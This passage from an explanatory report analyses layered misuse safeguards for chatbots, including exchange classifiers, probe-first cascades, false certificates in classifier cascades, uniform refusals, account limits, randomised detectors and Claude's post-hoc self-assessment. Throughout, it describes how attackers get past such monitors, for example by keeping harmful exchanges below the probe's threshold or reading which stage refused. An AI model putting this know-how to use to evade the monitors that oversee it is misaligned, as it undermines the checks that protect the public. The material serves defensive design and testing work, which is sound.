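Cunningham and colleagues replaced both filters with one "exchange classifier". It checks the prompt alone, then the answer in batches of tokens as the model generates it, using the whole conversation as context. A scattered request often becomes recognisable when the model starts to reassemble it, and coded language is easier to spot beside the prompt that set up the code. The researchers needed no special training method because their existing type of input filter also worked well on whole exchanges.

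The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the two filters, mainly because a larger model now checked the answers. The researchers then reduced the compute with two cascades, one that used a smaller exchange classifier to screen all traffic for a larger one, and another that used a probe to do the screening. The table compares the four systems. A serious attack is one that got answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

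| System | Relative computing cost | Serious attacks found | Attackers' queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small, then larger exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The attack counts are too small to rank the three newer systems. Even the difference between the two filters and the exchange classifier could easily be due to chance. Together, the newer systems had 8 serious attacks in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the two filters. If all four were equally robust, the newer systems would do at least this much better by chance a little less than 5% of the time. This calculation treats queries as independent, which they are not, and the researchers changed the questions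 and rewards between tests.

The savings are much clearer, but the cascade layout produced only some of them. Moving to a newer, better optimised classifier cut the cost to a third before the small classifier was added as a screen.

Unlike an output filter, an exchange classifier has the disadvantage of reading whatever false purpose the user has given. Cunningham and colleagues note that an operator could run both, which would restore a stage that judges the answer without seeing the user's stated purpose. Running both would also require more computation and add another source of false alarms.

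### When the first stage is the only one that matters

The probe in the final system sends about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier, and the rest gets no second check. If an attacker learns to keep 30% of harmful exchanges below the probe's threshold, the cascade misses at least 30% of them, however much the exchange classifier improves.

The probe also influences the decision on exchanges that it does forward. The system refuses an exchange if a weighted sum of the two scores is high enough:

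final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the threshold for refusal is zero and an attacker has lowered the probe's score to −2, which is still high enough for the probe to forward the exchange. The classifier's score must then exceed 2.44 for the system to refuse, whereas the classifier alone would refuse at any score above zero. This weighting improves accuracy when the two stages make different mistakes, but it gives an attacker another reason to concentrate on the probe.

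Anthropic's tests found no clear sign of this weakness. Adding a small classifier in front of a larger one left the rate of serious attacks almost unchanged, at about nine per million queries. However, attackers took an average of 33 hours to find one, less time than they needed against the exchange classifier alone. Nobody in the company's reward programme found a universal jailbreak for that cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Attackers found no universal jailbreak for the system with the probe in an estimated 1,736 hours.

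An operator can reduce the risk by also sending the larger classifier a random sample of the exchanges that pass the probe. Checking 1% of them would increase the larger classifier's workload by about 17%. If an attacker sent 100 harmful exchanges past the probe, there would be a 63% chance that the larger classifier examined at least one. The operator could also use the sample to estimate what the probe misses in ordinary use, which a plain cascade never records.

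### Why guarantees for single stages can fail in a cascade

Some classifiers can issue a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that their answer will stay the same if the input changes by no more than a set amount. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies a cascade that runs such classifiers in a fixed order and returns the first certified answer. It shows that the cascade can issue false certificates even when every certificate from its members is true.

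For example, suppose each input is a single number and a certificate covers changes of up to 1. Detector A accepts numbers above 4, and detector B accepts numbers above 8. A detector can certify its answer only for inputs more than 1 away from its boundary.

| Input | Detector A | Detector B | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | Accepts, not certified | Rejects, certified | Rejects, certified |
| 5.2 | Accepts, certified | Rejects, certified | Accepts, certified |

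At 4.8, A is too close to its boundary to certify its answer, so the cascade relies on B and certifies that it will reject everything between 3.8 and 5.8. But a change of only 0.4 moves the input to 5.2, where A can certify its answer and the cascade accepts. B still rejects 5.2, so its certificate is true, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that the cascade will keep using B's answer.

An escalation cascade has the same problem. If A screens inputs for B, an input at 3.8 goes to B, which rejects it with a certificate, but A accepts an input at 4.2, so B never receives it. A veto pipeline avoids the problem because one certified rejection is enough to reject every nearby input, whatever the other stages do. This guarantee holds only if all the stages receive the same input, so a stage that rewrites prompts can break it.

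Mangal and colleagues attacked 15 cascades of image classifiers that other researchers had built. One cascade classified 96.3% of handwritten digits correctly and issued certificates for them, but it withstood the attack on only 11.2%. Its best single member had valid certificates for 95.5%. They write that cascades almost always did worse than their best member, but their results show this for seven of the 15, all on digits. A stronger attack might also push the other eight below their best member.

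Mangal and colleagues propose a vote instead. The system certifies the winning answer only if its certified votes outnumber all uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any other answer. In their example, each of three classifiers validly certifies 50 of 100 images, and each of the first 75 images is certified by two classifiers. The vote can then certify those 75 images. If the certified sets did not overlap, it could certify none, because each image would have at most one certified vote against at least two uncertified ones. A vote therefore needs some agreement between its members, whereas a veto pipeline benefits most when its stages catch different inputs. With real data, Mangal and colleagues also found it difficult to improve on a single classifier.

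### Hiding which stage refused

An attacker who learns which stage refused an input can defeat the stages one at a time, which may reduce a search from a billion tries to a few thousand. To prevent this, an operator can return the same message after the same delay, whichever stage refused. The case for this design rests more on that arithmetic than on experiments with working services.

In a voice login, the bank would run every stage on every recording, even after one had rejected it, and reply after a fixed time. This takes a little extra computation and makes everyone wait for the slowest stage. An honest customer on a noisy line would also not learn that calling from a quieter room might help.

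Uniform timing is much harder for a chatbot that displays its answer as the model writes it. A refusal before the first word points to the input filter or the model, and an answer that stops halfway points to the output filter. To hide the difference, the service would have to delay every answer until all the checks finished. At 60 tokens per second, a typical 600-token answer would take ten seconds to appear. The service would also have to use a standard message in place of the model's own refusals, which can explain the problem or suggest a safer alternative.

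Even a perfectly uniform refusal tells the attacker that the attempt failed, and it does not stop attacks prepared on substitute detectors.

### Limits on attempts

Banks can stop a long search against one account by locking it after a few failed logins. But an attacker with a 3% chance per attempt can try once at each of 1,000 accounts and expect to get into 30 of them without reaching any account's limit. Banks therefore also need to look for related failures across accounts.

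Limits on failed login attempts lock out more legitimate customers than they would if errors were independent, because some customers have a persistent problem, such as a sore throat or a poor microphone. If a system wrongly rejects 3% of attempts and the errors are independent, about one customer in 37,000 will fail three times in a row. If 1% of customers fail 90% of the time, about one in 137 of all customers will. An attacker can also lock a customer out by failing on purpose.

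Chatbot users make many more requests, so a limit has to depend on how often the safeguards flag an account. Anthropic's final system had a refusal rate of 0.05%, so someone who sends 100 harmless requests a day would expect about 18 refusals a year. A service that banned people after ten refusals would lose many of its most active users. Counting only recent refusals avoids this, but an attacker can spread requests over time or open several accounts.

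Finding such patterns usually requires records, which some business customers do not let the provider keep. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic opened for public testing in November. The system looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

### Random choice among detectors

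An attacker can optimise an input more easily when the same detectors check every attempt. Suppose an operator has four detectors and picks two at random for each request. An input that fools three of the four will pass half the time, because half of the possible pairs leave out the one detector that catches it.

Running all four would stop that input every time. Choosing two at random therefore protects less against any particular input than a full veto pipeline does, but it takes half as much computation and causes fewer false alarms. If each detector independently rejects 1% of legitimate inputs, two together reject about 2% and four reject about 3.9%.

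Repeated attempts soon remove most of the benefit. An input with a 50% chance of passing on each attempt has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five. The operator can prevent this by choosing a pair of detectors for each account and keeping it for some time, so that repeating the same input gives the same result. An attack developed on one account may then fail on another.

A more patient attacker can optimise an input against all the detectors at once, as Carlini and Wagner did with a randomised image detector. Choosing among detectors at random is likely to help most when they share few weaknesses, but such detectors are more expensive to build and maintain. Users may find the results arbitrary, since the service could answer a harmless question for one person and refuse it for another.

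### Training on attacks against the whole pipeline

Developers usually train each stage to reduce its own errors, including errors on inputs that another stage already catches. They could instead search for inputs that pass every stage, add them to the training data of one or more stages, and repeat the search against the retrained system.

Existing evidence supports parts of this approach. Joint training made voice systems better at rejecting fakes but often worse at rejecting casual impostors. Most of those systems were trained on ordinary fakes. For chatbots, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using automated attacks to improve future training data, but they did not do so in their study. Anthropic's earlier input filter is a partial example of the approach, since it was trained to block prompts that would hide harm from the output filter.

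The repeated searches take a lot of computation. If each search tries 720 versions of a request, as Alotaibi and Ahmed's did, then ten rounds of 1,000 requests each need 7.2 million runs of the pipeline. Developers must also add harmless inputs that resemble the attacks, or the stages may learn to reject anything unusual.

An attacker can respond with a method that the training search never tried. Training every stage on the same attacks could also make their remaining misses overlap more. Developers can reduce this risk by training different stages on different attacks, although each stage would then learn from fewer examples. They also need to keep some attack methods out of training to test whether the improvement extends to attacks the stages haven't seen.

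### Review after the answer

A service can also check for misuse after the user has received the answer, which is too late to prevent harm from that answer but gives the attacker no immediate sign of detection. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this with the same model that answered. After each response, the system adds a short hidden instruction, and Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused.

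On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

Self-assessment takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. According to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the model writes only about ten extra tokens, and the computation needed to serve users rises by less than 2%. Rereading everything with a separate safety model can add nearly a quarter.

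The 1% false-positive rate would be too high for blocking. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a million conversations would produce 780 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. Anthropic therefore groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several serious flags in a day to its safety team. If false flags were independent, an account with ten harmless conversations in a day would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of getting three or more. But a toxicologist or security researcher may ask similar questions all day and set off the same false alarm each time. Administrators can reduce these false alarms by listing approved work in the hidden instruction.

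A model that answered a harmful request may be a poor judge of the exchange. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a prompt that persuaded the model to cooperate may also affect its review, whereas a separate classifier is at least isolated from that persuasion. Ghanem cites evidence that models used as judges favour models that resemble them. However, the model reviews a complete answer under a different instruction, and Anthropic trained it specifically for this task.

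凤凰网 reports that using self-assessment to block attacks immediately would reduce their success rate only from 79% to 54%. According to the article, this is because attackers could see what caused a refusal and try again. Weaknesses shared by the answering model and its review could also contribute, and the two success rates alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

The 78% figure also does not show how often self-assessment catches conversations in which the model cooperated, because the flagged conversations can include ones in which it refused. Suppose the stronger classifier flags 100 conversations, the model refused in 70 of them, and self-assessment flags all 70. An overall rate of 78% would then mean that self-assessment caught only 8 of the 30 in which the model cooperated. Joint failure concerns conversations of this second kind, so an operator should measure the detection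 rate on them separately.

Claude may also have inherited blind spots from Claude Mythos Preview, the more capable model that wrote the examples from which Claude learned to assess conversations. The 78% excludes any harm that the stronger comparison classifier also fails to recognise. Keeping a separate classifier or fixed rules alongside self-assessment would reduce the dependence on Claude's training but give up some of the savings.

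### Testing the assembled pipeline

To measure how much any of these designs reduces joint failure, the operator has to let attackers target the whole pipeline with several methods, because testing its parts separately cannot show this. The operator also has to run the same attacks without the safeguards for comparison, and report what access the attackers had and how many attempts they made.

During these tests, every stage should judge every input, even if another stage has already rejected it. In normal operation, a veto pipeline often stops at the first rejection, so its logs do not show whether later stages would have caught the same attack. An escalation cascade's logs do not show how later stages would have judged the inputs that the first stage accepted. Running every stage on every input takes more computation, but it lets the operator count joint misses directly and find the stage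 whose improvement would remove most of them.

The operator should measure false alarms on the assembled pipeline too, because they can exceed what separate tests predict, as they did in Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack. Reporting only the attack success rate can make a nearly unusable system look excellent.

Results are also hard to compare when testers define success differently. One team may count any harmful sentence, while another counts only a method that gets the model to answer every question in detail. Developers and governments have no agreed framework for grading the severity of jailbreaks, so Anthropic has proposed one. Anthropic also invites outside researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

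Tests also need to cover every way people can reach the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and many of them could hold open-ended conversations. Miss rates measured with the classifiers running did not apply to those platforms.

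A change to any part of the system can make earlier test results unreliable. A new language model may answer the same prompt differently, which changes the text the output filter receives. Its activations will also differ, so developers must refit any probe trained on them. Changing one threshold can alter which inputs reach the next stage of a cascade.

Repeating a full test after every change would be slow and expensive. People spent 1,736 hours attacking Anthropic's final system, which is about ten months of full-time work for one person. An operator can instead rerun stored attacks after each small change and commission new ones after larger changes. Passing these tests shows only that known attacks still fail, so the operator also needs new attacks at regular intervals, even if the pipeline has not changed.
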